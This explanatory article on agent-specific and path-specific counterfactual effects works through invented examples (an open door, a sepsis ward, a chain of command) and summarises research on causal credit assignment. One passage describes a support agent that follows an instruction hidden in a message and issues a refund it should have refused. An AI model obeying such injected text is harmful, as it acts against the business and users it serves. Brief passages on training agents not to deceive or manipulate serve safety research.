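# Agent-specific and path-specific counterfactual effects in multi-agent sequential decision making

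## The question, the model and a worked case

Agent-specific and path-specific counterfactual effects are quantities from causal inference, used where several agents, human or artificial, act over time in a shared environment. One agent acts, the others see the result and respond, the environment changes by its own mechanics, and a harm later occurs. The quantities measure how much of the action's effect on that harm came through the other agents' responses and how much came through the environment. They are counterfactual because they compare what happened with what would have happened in the same case had the agent acted otherwise.

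The term "agent-specific effect" comes from *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), which starts with a hospital example. An AI system suggests treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can accept or override the suggestion. The patient does badly, and an analyst finds that the patient would probably have recovered had the system suggested treatment E. E may still be no better for the patient than C, since the clinician might have rejected E and chosen a treatment that worked. The change of suggestion would then have a large effect on the outcome, but only through the clinician, and the analyst would be wrong to hold the size of that effect against the system.

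Statisticians have long called the study of such routes mediation analysis. A drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways, and the analyst wants to know how much of the effect comes through each route. This approach becomes unwieldy with many agents and many steps. In a follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of causal paths from one action to the outcome can grow exponentially, and that some of those paths are not useful to someone who wants an explanation. They sort the paths into those that run through the agents' behaviour and those that run through the environment.

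Engineers who build teams of language-model agents face the same question. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that errors in such teams often go unnoticed until they have passed through other agents' steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems and asked three experts to name the agent and the step responsible. By their counterfactual test, an action qualifies as a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to suit, turns the failure into a success. If several actions qualify, they pick the earliest. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and even a confident label assigns the whole failure to one agent at one step, however much of the failure came about through other agents' actions.

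### A door left open

In an invented example, a caretaker goes home in the evening and leaves the door of a building open. It rains that night and water gets in. A visitor comes past, goes in and steals. The visitor's rule is to go in if the door is open and walk on if it is closed. The owner's loss, in arbitrary units, depends on the door and on what the visitor does.

| | Visitor goes in | Visitor walks on |
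|---|---|---|
| Door open | 10 | 2 |
| Door closed | 1 (tries to go in and damages the lock) | 0 |

The loss of 2 is from water damage alone, and the loss of 10 is from water damage and theft. All four figures are for the night as it was, with rain. The loss of 1 is for something this visitor would never do, because the visitor's rule is to leave closed doors alone. The table includes it because some ways of dividing up the caretaker's effect involve imagining that combination of actions.

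The top left cell shows what happened. If the caretaker had closed the door, the visitor would have walked on and the owner's loss would have been 0 instead of 10. Part of that reduction comes from the floors staying dry, which involves no second person, and part comes from the visitor staying out.

### The model

The usual formal setting is the multi-agent Markov decision process, in which several agents act in each state. It consists of a set of states, a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a probability for each possible starting state, a fixed number of steps (the horizon, h), and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and joint action (one action from each agent). "Markov" means that, given the current state and joint action, the next state's probabilities do not depend on anything earlier. Triantafyllou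 and colleagues count any reward or cost as part of the state, which saves notation. The owner's loss is therefore a feature of the final state.

Each agent also has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Given the state, the agents choose independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities that their policies assign to the individual actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and joint actions, up to the final state.

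The door case fits this model with a horizon of two. In the starting state it is evening and the caretaker acts, while the visitor is elsewhere and can only do nothing. In the next state the door is open or closed, the caretaker has gone home, and the visitor acts. The final state holds the loss. The trajectory is: evening, caretaker leaves the door open, door open, visitor goes in, loss of 10.

A model of this kind supplies transition probabilities, which are enough to forecast what tends to happen when caretakers leave doors open. They are not enough to work out what would have happened on this particular night, because that requires holding fixed the night's chance events, such as the rain, and transition probabilities don't specify how to do that.

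A structural causal model does have one. It is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and its own unobserved noise. To write a multi-agent Markov decision process in this form, Triantafyllou and colleagues give every state and every action one equation and one noise term:

starting state = f(noise)

next state = f(current state, joint action, noise)

action of an agent = f(current state, noise)

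Each f is a different function, and each noise term is a separate variable. With n agents and h steps there are h + 1 equations for states and n × h for actions, so the door case has seven, several of them trivial. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out a hidden common cause behind, say, the weather and the visitor's mood. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms, so once each has a value, the equations produce exactly one trajectory.

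The equations must match the process they came from. For a given state and joint action, the noise values that lead to a particular next state must have a total probability equal to that state's probability under the transition function. The equations for actions must match the policies in the same way.

Such equations always exist. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, prove this for a single agent that sees only part of the state, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the result carries over to several agents. The construction uses a noise term that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It divides that interval into one stretch for each possible result, as long as that result's probability, and the result is the one whose stretch the noise falls in. For example, a less predictable visitor might go through an open door 70% of the time and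 try a closed one 10% of the time. One equation that fits has the visitor go through an open door if the noise is 0.7 or less, and try a closed door if the noise is 0.1 or less.

### From the record to what would have happened

With the process in this form, computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction, which come from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

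1. Infer the noise. Before anyone looks at the record, each noise term has its ordinary distribution. The trajectory rules out every value that would not have produced it, and the analyst keeps what is left. Because the trajectory includes every state, this can go one transition at a time: the noise behind a transition follows from the recorded state, the recorded action and the recorded next state, as in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021).
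2. Change the action. The analyst deletes the equation for the action in question and puts the alternative in its place as a constant. Every other equation stays, including the ones by which the other agents choose their later actions.
3. Recompute. The analyst runs the equations forward from the changed action, using the noise from step 1.

Buesing and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who accepted one of two job offers and later wonders about the other. From a month at her firm and a friend's news of the other firm, she has learned a good deal about circumstances she did not know when she chose. She can now judge the job she turned down under those circumstances, which is more informative than relying on what she had expected of an average employer.

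Step 1 keeps only the noise values that lead to the recorded trajectory, so if the analyst changes nothing in step 2, step 3 returns that trajectory exactly. Any difference in the recomputed outcome therefore comes only from the change of action. If more than one noise value fits the record, the analyst draws many values, recomputes the outcome for each and averages the results. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 draws for each effect in their experiments.

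In the caretaker example, we have little to infer because the visitor's rule is deterministic and the water on the floor shows that it rained. Changing the caretaker's action closes the door. When we recompute what follows, the visitor finds the door closed and walks on, and it still rains, but the building is shut.

### The total counterfactual effect

The total counterfactual effect is the expected change in a recorded outcome had one action been different, with everything downstream free to respond. Write a* for the action taken, a for the alternative and Y for the outcome:

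total counterfactual effect = E[Y under a, given the trajectory] − Y as recorded

E is the expected value, averaged over the noise values that are possible given the trajectory. The term to the right of the minus sign needs no average because that outcome occurred. For the caretaker, the total effect of closing the door is 0 − 10 = −10, which is negative because closing it would have lowered the loss.

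When the outcome either happens or does not, Y is 1 or 0 and the effect is a change in probability. For a simulated sepsis treatment that failed, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Because the treatment failed, Y was 0, and the total effect of that action is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

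"Total" means that everything downstream can respond to the change. Other agents see the new state and follow their usual policies, and the environment continues from there. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, applies the same idea to a larger change. It replaces all of one agent's actions with actions from a baseline policy, lets the other agents and the environment respond, and averages the results over different baseline actions. The decisive error of Zhang and colleagues is similar. Its outcome is either failure or success, but it assumes that later actions are adjusted to be correct, which is more generous than letting the other agents act as they would have.

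An average interventional effect is a different quantity, and people easily confuse the two. It is the average outcome if someone imposed a on all the cases that might arise, minus the average outcome if someone imposed a*:

average interventional effect = E[Y under a] − E[Y under a*]

There is no trajectory in this formula. The noise keeps its ordinary distribution, and step 1 drops out.

The two can be far apart when the visitor is less predictable. The rain and the table of losses stay the same, but the visitor follows the equation with the cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.1. If the door is open, the average loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it is closed, the average loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the average interventional effect of closing it is −7.5.

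Suppose the door was open one night and this visitor went in. The noise must then have been 0.7 or less. One seventh of that range lies at or below 0.1, where the visitor would also have tried a closed door. The expected loss with the door closed is therefore 1/7, about 0.14, and the total counterfactual effect is about −9.86. If the visitor instead walked past the open door, the noise was above 0.7, so the visitor would certainly have left a closed door alone, and the effect is 0 − 2 = −2.

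An insurer deciding whether to pay for a self-closing door needs the −7.5. Someone asking how much the caretaker's carelessness mattered on the night of the theft needs the −9.86. The two figures are consistent, since visitors go in on 70% of the nights with an open door, and 0.7 × (−9.86) + 0.3 × (−2) comes to −7.5. Buesing and colleagues prove in general that averaging counterfactual results over the cases the process generates gives the interventional results. The −9.86 is less secure than the −7.5, because a different equation with the same probabilities can give −10 for the same night. *WhatIf* (2026) makes the general point that models can share every average effect and still differ on individual ones.

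The same distinction arises in practice when people try to get a counterfactual by rerunning a system. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the run of a language-model agent as a structural causal model, redraws one step and lets the agent continue from there many times. His example is a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction and issues a refund it should have refused. Redrawing an early, harmless step also redraws everything after it, including the decision to refund. The harmless step then appears to matter, because the agent may refuse the refund on a rerun. Shah deals with this by looking for the last step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. He notes that using the same random draws in every branch would remove the problem at its source, but that this is hard once the conversations have diverged. Step 1 of the three-step computation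 does keep the chance events the same, but it requires the equations, which a log of the agent's run does not contain.

### How much of it ran through the visitor?

The total of −10 for the original, predictable visitor covers both routes, one from the door to the water on the floor and the other from the door through the visitor's decision to the theft.

The table of losses does not determine the shares, because the amount the visitor adds to the loss depends on whether the door is open. Going in adds 8 if the door is open, and trying to go in adds 1 if it is closed. If the losses were additive, the two numbers would be equal and the division would be trivial. *COSAC* (2026), a method for assigning credit to each member of a cooperative team, cleanly divides an agent's credit into a direct part and a part that runs through the agents who act later. It does so by assuming that the team's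 reward is a sum of separate contributions, one per agent, and the paper describes the clean split as "an artifact of additivity". That assumption fails here because the theft requires an open door.

So the analyst has to decide how to treat the visitor when varying the door. One approach keeps the visitor's recorded action. Another uses the action the visitor would have taken if the door had been closed, and measures the effect of that response alone. A third lets the visitor follow a different policy, and a fourth allows only effects that an experiment could test. These approaches give different answers to the question about the caretaker, even though all the losses and the events of the night are known.

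## First view: hold the other agents' actions as they were

Suppose an analyst changes the caretaker's action in the model to closing the door and keeps the visitor's recorded action. The visitor still tries to go in and damages the lock, so the owner loses 1 instead of 10. On this view the caretaker's own effect on the loss is 1 − 10 = −9. The calculation leaves out what the visitor would have done on finding the door closed.

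This approach has the advantage of separating what an agent did to the world from what it led other people to do. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) illustrates this advantage with a medical example. Doctors suspect a birth-control pill of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy can cause clots, so the pill's total effect in a group of women depends on how many of them would otherwise have become pregnant. Its direct effect is a biological relationship that doesn't depend on such things, so researchers can carry it over from one population to another. In the same way, the −9 depends on what the visitor did that night but not on the visitor's character.

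Freezing the other actions is also easy for an engineer to picture, as it means changing one entry in the log, leaving the other entries alone and running the environment forward. In Shah's refund example, this gives the harmless early step an effect of zero, because the refund goes out either way if the later entries stay as they were.

The most practical argument is that the analyst needs no model of how the other agents choose. With the less predictable visitor, the total effect on the night of the theft is −9.86 or −10, depending on the analyst's equation for the visitor, but the frozen effect is −9 either way. If the other agent is a clinician or another company's language model, nobody may be able to write down its policy. The analyst still needs the equations for the environment, which is where the loss of 1 comes from.

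### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl considers an action, an outcome Y and a mediator Z, a variable that lies between the two. In the door case the mediator is the visitor's decision. Write Y(a, z) for the outcome when the action is a and someone sets the mediator to z, and Z(a) for the value that the mediator takes by itself under a. For a single case, with its chance events fixed, Pearl's definitions are:

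controlled direct effect at z = Y(a, z) − Y(a*, z)

natural direct effect = Y(a, Z(a*)) − Y(a*)

natural indirect effect = Y(a*, Z(a)) − Y(a*)

For the controlled direct effect, the analyst changes the action and holds the mediator at a chosen value. For the natural direct effect, the analyst also changes the action but holds the mediator at the value it takes under a*. For the natural indirect effect, the action stays at a* and the mediator changes to the value it would have had under a. Pearl points out that the indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing other variables can't block a direct arrow from the action to the outcome.

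For the original, predictable visitor, the effects of closing the door are:

| Effect | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 − 10 | −10 |
| Controlled direct, visitor goes in | 1 − 10 | −9 |
| Controlled direct, visitor walks on | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Natural direct | 1 − 10 | −9 |
| Natural indirect | 2 − 10 | −8 |

The natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to −17, much larger in magnitude than the total effect, because both include the theft. Either closing the door or keeping the visitor away would have prevented it.

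Both natural effects involve a nested counterfactual, which combines values from scenarios that cannot all occur together. In the natural direct effect, the door is closed but the visitor does what they would do if it were open. Combining scenarios in this way makes natural effects hard to measure in a population. Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A researcher can measure a controlled direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin. To measure the natural direct effect, the researcher would have to give each treated patient the dose they would take if untreated, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

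The two kinds of direct effect can also differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is positive when the patient is made to take aspirin.

An analyst with a trajectory is better off than the researcher, because Z(a*) is what happened and can be read from the log, which in this case records that the visitor went in. For a recorded case, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at the recorded value, so both are −9 in the table.

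Averages over many nights bring the other values back in. In simple models, where no hidden cause confounds the variables, Pearl shows that the average natural direct effect is a weighted average of controlled ones:

average natural direct effect = sum over z of [E(Y given a, z) − E(Y given a*, z)] × P(z given a*)

The less predictable visitor goes through an open door 70% of the time, so the average is 0.7 × (−9) + 0.3 × (−2) = −6.9. The corresponding formula for the natural indirect effect keeps the door open and changes only how often the visitor goes in, from 70% to 10%, which gives 10 × (0.1 − 0.7) + 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = −4.8.

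Pearl also argues that natural effects answer questions that people really ask. A firm may want to know whether it would benefit from concealing a decision from a competitor. This is a natural direct effect, because the firm acts differently while the competitor acts as it would have without the decision. The firm may also want to know what it would gain by bluffing the competitor into believing the decision had been made, which is a natural indirect effect. For the caretaker, −9 is the effect of closing the door without the visitor knowing, and −8 is the effect of leaving it open and persuading the visitor that it is closed.

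A US appeals court used a similar comparison in a 1996 employment case that Pearl quotes. It asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". An applicant's qualifications may depend on race or sex, through schooling for instance, but the court's test holds them fixed because the case concerns only what the employer did.

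### Switching arrows off

Most analyses need more than one mediator. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe direct and indirect effects using a graph that can include any number of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The natural direct effect is the effect along the single arrow from the action to the outcome, with all other arrows "turned off". The natural indirect effect is the effect with that arrow off and the others on. More generally, an analyst can turn off any set of arrows, and the effect that remains is a path-specific effect.

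An arrow that is off still carries a value, the one it would have carried under a*. Formally, the analyst builds a modified model and computes the total effect there. If a variable's original equation is

value = f(causes whose arrows are on, causes whose arrows are off, noise)

then in the modified model each cause whose arrow is on enters with its new value, and each cause whose arrow is off enters with the value it has under a*. The noise is the same in both.

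In the door case, the caretaker's action determines the state of the door. One arrow runs from the door to the owner's loss, and another runs from the door to the visitor's decision, which also has an arrow to the loss. If the analyst turns off the arrow from the door to the visitor, the visitor's equation receives "open" and the loss equation receives "closed", which gives −9. If the analyst instead turns off the arrow from the door to the loss, the visitor's equation receives "closed" and the loss equation receives "open", which gives −8. Fixing the door itself could not give either result, because it would block both routes at once. Pearl calls the method "path switching, instead of variable fixing".

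Avin and colleagues use a medical example to show that path-specific effects cover more than direct and indirect ones. The drug AZT can give AIDS patients pneumonia and severe headaches. They take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects their survival directly. A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly could turn off only the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Survival is then computed with the antibiotics the patient would have taken without AZT, while the pneumonia and painkillers respond to AZT as usual. The difference between this effect and the total effect shows how much the change in antibiotics affects survival. Avin and colleagues prove that no set of experiments can determine this path-specific effect in this graph, even though it is a sensible quantity to want.

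### Freezing over several steps

In a multi-agent Markov decision process, the arrows into an agent's action come from the current state. Turning off all the arrows into all later actions keeps every one of those actions at its recorded value. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the result the state-specific effect:

state-specific effect = E[Y under a, with every later action as recorded, given the trajectory] − Y as recorded

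This view holds all later actions as recorded, including those of the agent whose action the analyst changed, but lets the states change. The analyst follows the usual three steps, except that each recomputed state and the recorded joint action determine the next state, until the end. Any difference in the outcome therefore comes only through the environment. In the door case, only the visitor acts later, so the state-specific effect is the −9 from before.

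Triantafyllou and colleagues computed a state-specific effect in a grid game where two trained actors carry coloured objects to delivery points, as instructed by a language-model planner. In the recorded run, both actors pick up a pink object and take it to the pink delivery point. On the way they cross coloured cells that impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the cell's colour. In the counterfactual, one actor disobeys and picks up a green object. If everyone can respond, the planner then tells that actor to deliver to the green point. For the state-specific effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues kept all the recorded moves and worked out the penalties as though the actor were carrying the green object.

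Complete freezing also removes effects that most people would want to keep. In the refund example, suppose the analyst changes the step where the support agent opened the message containing the hidden instruction. If the decision to refund stays as recorded, the refund still goes out, so opening the message has zero effect, like the harmless step.

An analyst can avoid this by freezing only some of the agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the agents who stay free the effect agents, since they are the ones through whom the analyst wants to trace the effect. Their procedure for the path-specific effect runs as follows:

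1. Draw a value for every noise term from the values that fit the trajectory.
2. Set the action in question to the alternative, and set every later action of the other agents (everyone except the effect agents) to its recorded value.
3. Run the equations forward. The effect agents choose by their own equations in whatever states now arise.
4. Note whether the outcome of interest occurs.

After many draws, the analyst takes the share in which the outcome occurred and subtracts 1 if it occurred in the record, or 0 if it did not.

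For example, if the analyst freezes the AI's later suggestions but not the clinician's actions, the clinician reacts to the patient's changed condition while the AI repeats its original recommendations. The analyst then needs a model of the clinician's policy. This loses some of the practical advantage of freezing, because the analyst can skip modeling only the agents whose actions stay frozen.

The effect this procedure measures through an agent can include effects that don't pass through that agent. The procedure turns off only the arrows into the frozen agents' actions, so the action's effects through the environment remain in the result. If the visitor is the effect agent in the door case, there is nobody left to freeze, and the procedure gives −10, the same as the total effect. That includes the water damage, which the visitor had nothing to do with. In their sepsis simulations, Triantafyllou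 and colleagues found that this measure could be positive for a clinician who always followed the AI, which is one reason they proposed a different one.

### Training an agent to ignore a route

Path-specific effects can be used to design agents as well as to analyse recorded cases. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent to maximise the effect of its actions along some paths only, so gains that arrive by other paths don't count.

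Farquhar and colleagues want to exclude the paths that run through what they call "delicate" parts of the environment. A part is delicate if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and an agent that sets out to change it can easily do harm. One example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. A system rewarded for clicks can do well by showing people what they like or by making their tastes more predictable. Few designers would want to write down which tastes people ought to have, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove any incentive for the system to influence tastes.

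They do it by scoring each action as though it had no influence on the delicate part:

path-specific objective = return under a, with the delicate state as it would have been under a default action

(The full definition also subtracts the return under the default action, which doesn't change which action is best.) Under the graphical test they use, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its reward. In the modified model, no such chain passes through the delicate state.

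Training, unlike a log, provides no recorded value for the delicate state, so the designer has to decide what "would have been" means. Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to simulate how the state would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. If that is too difficult, the designer can write a rule for how the state usually develops, or hold it at its current value. Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, training a recommender against a frozen model of a person's preferences is the same as holding the delicate state at a fixed value.

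In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects the 10. The path-specific agent is rewarded as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues also made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which was now clear. On a score that deducts 11 for pushing, this agent averaged 0.9, against −1 for the ordinary one.

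A second experiment simulated recommendations for ten types of user, all designed to become more interested in whatever they saw. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, whichever of the three defaults was used, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences moved even when the system recommended articles at random, and faster when its recommendations were accurate, so an agent may change people a good deal without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

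*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied the method to games between two agents, a setting closer to the caretaker and the visitor. During training, the experimenters removed the arrow from one player's decision to the other's so that the first would not learn to deceive the second. This also kept the agent from learning anything in a game where influencing the other player was the only way to score.

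*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes arrows that run forward in time instead of arrows into a particular part of the state. The agent learns from each step's immediate reward and approval score. Using the same graphical test, the paper proves that this agent has an incentive to control the state its action directly leads to and the reward and approval for that step, but no later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control the later states and rewards too.

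### The visitor at the closed door

Designers can treat the modified model as a training device, so it matters little whether its situations could really occur. Someone who uses a frozen effect to explain a particular night must explain why the visitor is at the closed door, because the −9 depends on a cell in the loss table that this visitor's rule excludes.

The frozen effect depends on that cell. If the damage to the lock had cost 6 instead of 1, the frozen effect would have been −4, although every night with this visitor would have gone the same way and the total effect would still have been −10. The model always has a value for the cell, because a transition function covers every joint action in every state, including combinations that the agents' policies never produce. But no record of this visitor will ever contain a closed door with the visitor trying to get in, so the analyst can't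 check that value against data. Freezing the visitor's actions therefore removes the need to model the visitor but requires a better model of the building.

It's also doubtful that the −9 isolates what the caretaker did to the building. Only 2 of it comes from keeping the floors dry, and the other 7 comes from stopping a thief who is still trying to get in, minus the cost of the lock. An analyst who wants only the water damage can use the controlled direct effect with the visitor walking on, which is −2, but the visitor did not walk on that night.

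Pearl's idea of concealment is one defence of holding the visitor's actions fixed. If the visitor doesn't know that the caretaker has closed the door, it is reasonable to walk up to it and try to go in. This defence works for a single step, and it is probably the best reading of the −9, but it is much harder to maintain over a longer trajectory. Suppose the log had recorded the visitor going in, climbing the stairs and picking up a laptop. With the door closed and those actions frozen, the visitor tries the door, then climbs stairs on the other side of it, then picks up a laptop in a room the visitor never reached. Concealment can't explain this, since the visitor has known about the door since the first step. The grid game has a milder version of the same problem, because the actor with the green object walks on to the pink delivery point, where only pink objects earn a reward. The recorded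 actions make less sense the further the changed action moves the world from the recorded one.

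## Second view: count the responses the other agents would have made

An analyst can instead replace the visitor's recorded action with the one the visitor would have taken if the door had been closed, and leave the rest of the night as it was, including the open door. For one visitor who makes one decision, this gives Pearl's natural indirect effect, which was −8 for closing the door.

Triantafyllou and colleagues extended the idea to agents who act many times and react to one another. Their agent-specific effect is the change in the outcome when chosen agents, called the effect agents, act as they would have under the alternative and the other agents act as recorded.

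### Two days on a ward

The hospital example shows why the extension needs some care. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C on Monday, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. By Tuesday the patient's condition has changed. The AI makes another suggestion, and the clinician responds again. The analyst wants to know how much of the effect of suggesting E instead of C on Monday would have come through the clinician.

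If the treatment ended on Monday, a path-specific effect would be enough. This effect supposes that the clinician sees suggestion E, while the patient's outcome depends on suggestion C and the clinician's action. If the clinician does not override E, the patient still gets C, and the effect is zero.

The obvious extension to two days is to turn off the arrow from Monday's suggestion to Tuesday's condition and keep the AI's Tuesday suggestion as recorded, but this can leave out a response the clinician would have made. Triantafyllou and colleagues test it on a clinician who ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical state. Changing Monday's suggestion to E doesn't affect what this clinician does on Monday. It doesn't affect Tuesday either, because the model still computes the patient's condition from C. The effect through this clinician is therefore always zero, even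 though E might have put the patient in a critical state by Tuesday, and the clinician would then have taken over.

Restoring the arrow gives the first view's procedure, which has the opposite fault of crediting the clinician with the patient's own reaction to E.

The clinician's part is hard to isolate because the patient's condition affects both the clinician's decisions and how the patient fares afterwards. To isolate it, we have the clinician respond to the condition the patient would have had under E, while the patient's own condition develops from the treatment actually suggested.

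### Three runs of the same case

Triantafyllou and colleagues achieve this with natural interventions. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a constant that the analyst picks, whereas a natural intervention sets it to the value it would have taken under some other intervention. The calculation uses three runs of the model, all with the same noise:

1. **Alternative run.** Set the action to a and let every agent respond by its usual policy. Write down the later actions of the effect agents.
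2. **Recorded run.** Keep the action at a*. Write down the later actions of everyone else.
3. **Mixed run.** Keep the action at a*. Make the effect agents take their actions from the alternative run and everyone else take theirs from the recorded run. Let the states develop by their own equations, and note the outcome.

The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the recorded run. When there is a trajectory, the recorded run is simply what happened, and the analyst has only the other two to compute:

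agent-specific effect = E[Y under a*, with the effect agents' later actions as they would be under a and everyone else's as recorded, given the trajectory] − Y as recorded

There is also an average form, which needs no trajectory. The recorded run then becomes a run under some reference action a*, and the noise keeps its ordinary distribution:

average agent-specific effect = E[Y under a*, with the effect agents' later actions as they would be under a and everyone else's as under a*] − E[Y under a*]

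The 2024 paper states both versions in terms of the probability of a particular outcome and calls the one conditioned on a trajectory the "counterfactual" agent-specific effect. The follow-up by Triantafyllou and colleagues uses expected values, as above, and leaves "counterfactual" out of the name.

The less predictable visitor, who goes through an open door 70% of the time and tries a closed one 10% of the time, shows how the two forms are related. On the night of the theft, there was a 1/7 chance that this visitor would also have tried a closed door. The door is open in the mixed run, so the visitor goes in with probability 1/7 and walks on with probability 6/7. The expected loss is 10/7 + 12/7, or about 3.14, and the effect through the visitor is about −6.86. On a night when the visitor walked past the open door, they would have left a closed door alone too, so the mixed run matches the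 record and the effect is 0. The average agent-specific effect over all nights is therefore 0.7 × (−6.86) + 0.3 × 0 = −4.8.

The −6.86 depends on the analyst's equation for the visitor and is more sensitive to that choice than the total effect is. Suppose the noise values that lead this visitor to try a closed door are the top tenth of the range instead of the bottom tenth. The probabilities are the same, but a visitor who went in would now certainly have left a closed door alone. The total effect changes from −9.86 to −10, and the effect through the visitor changes from −6.86 to −8. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data alone do not determine agent-specific effects, and they add an assumption about the noise under which they do.

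### A natural indirect effect with a long mediator

The average of −4.8 is also the average natural indirect effect for this visitor. To see why, write Z for the visitor's action. Once the noise is fixed, the outcome depends only on the caretaker's action and on Z, so the recorded outcome is Y(a*, Z(a*)), or Y(a*) for short. The alternative run supplies Z(a), and the mixed run puts it together with a*:

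agent-specific effect = Y(a*, Z(a)) − Y(a*)

This is Pearl's formula for the natural indirect effect. The two quantities coincide whenever one other agent acts once and nobody acts after that.

They also coincide if every agent is an effect agent, however many steps follow. Let Z be the list of all later actions, by every agent at every step. For fixed noise, the first action determines the next state, that state and the first entries in Z determine the state after it, and so on to the outcome. The outcome is therefore again a function of the first action and Z, so the formula applies unchanged. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this quantity the total agent-specific effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a natural indirect effect as the contribution along all pathways through a single mediator. With Z as the mediator, these are all the pathways that pass through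 at least one later action.

The list includes later actions by the agent whose first action the analyst changed. In the grid game from the first view, one actor picks up a green object against the planner's instructions. The entire effect through the agents came from that actor's later moves.

With only some of the agents as effect agents, the list divides in two. Write N for the effect agents and R for the rest:

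agent-specific effect = Y(a*, Z_N(a), Z_R(a*)) − Y(a*)

This differs from a natural indirect effect with Z_N as the mediator, where the agents in R could react to what the effect agents did differently. Here the analyst holds the agents in R to what they did under a*, so the effect excludes their reactions.

### Why two scenarios are not enough

In the ward example, with the clinician as the only effect agent, the calculation needs three versions of the patient's condition on Tuesday. The clinician's Tuesday decision is based on the condition the patient would have had under E. The AI's Tuesday suggestion is based on the recorded condition. Wednesday's condition follows from Tuesday's condition in the mixed run, where the patient had C on Monday unless seeing E led the clinician to override.

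A path-specific effect can use only two versions of any variable, the one in the modified model and the one under a*. If the AI is also an effect agent, no agent in the mixed run acts on the recorded condition, so two versions are enough. The analyst can then get the agent-specific effect by swapping the roles of a and a* in a path-specific effect and adding the total effect. If the AI is not an effect agent, two versions are too few, so path-specific effects can't express agent-specific effects in general.

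Triantafyllou and colleagues define a broader family, fixed path-specific effects, in which arrows come in three kinds. The first action stays at a*, and each variable follows its original equation with inputs from three sources:

value = f(causes on ordinary arrows, causes on effect arrows as under a, causes on reference arrows as under a*, noise)

The fixed path-specific effect is the outcome of this modified model minus the outcome under a*. For an agent-specific effect, the effect arrows are those leaving the effect agents' later actions, and the reference arrows are those leaving everyone else's. The arrows from each state to the next stay ordinary. The proof that the modified model reproduces the mixed run is by induction over time steps. Both start from the same state after the first action, and if they agree on one state, every input to the next state is also the same.

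Ordinary path-specific effects also belong to this family. To get one, the analyst uses no reference arrows, exchanges a and a*, and adds the total effect. In the door case, one path-specific effect gives "open" to the visitor's equation and "closed" to the loss equation. After the exchange, closing the door is the baseline, and the only change is that the visitor behaves as though it were open, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. Adding the total effect of −10 gives −9, as before.

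### An order passed down the line

A chain of command illustrates the difference between the two kinds of effect. In an invented example, a manager can order a harmful action, a relay passes on every order, and an operator carries out any order that arrives. Without an order, the relay sends nothing and the operator does nothing. On the recorded day, the manager gives the order, the relay passes it on, the operator acts, and the loss is 1. If the manager had withheld the order, the loss would have been 0, so the total effect of withholding it is −1.

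The path-specific effect through the operator holds the relay's action fixed, so the relay passes the order on even when the manager withholds it. The operator then acts on the order and the loss is still 1. The effect is therefore 0, although the operator did the harm and would not have done it without the order.

Take the agent-specific effect with the operator as the effect agent. The operator does nothing in the alternative run. In the mixed run, the manager gives the order, the relay passes it on as recorded, and the operator does nothing, so the loss is 0 and the effect is −1. If the relay is the effect agent instead, the relay stays silent in the mixed run and the operator acts as recorded, so the loss is 1 and the effect is 0.

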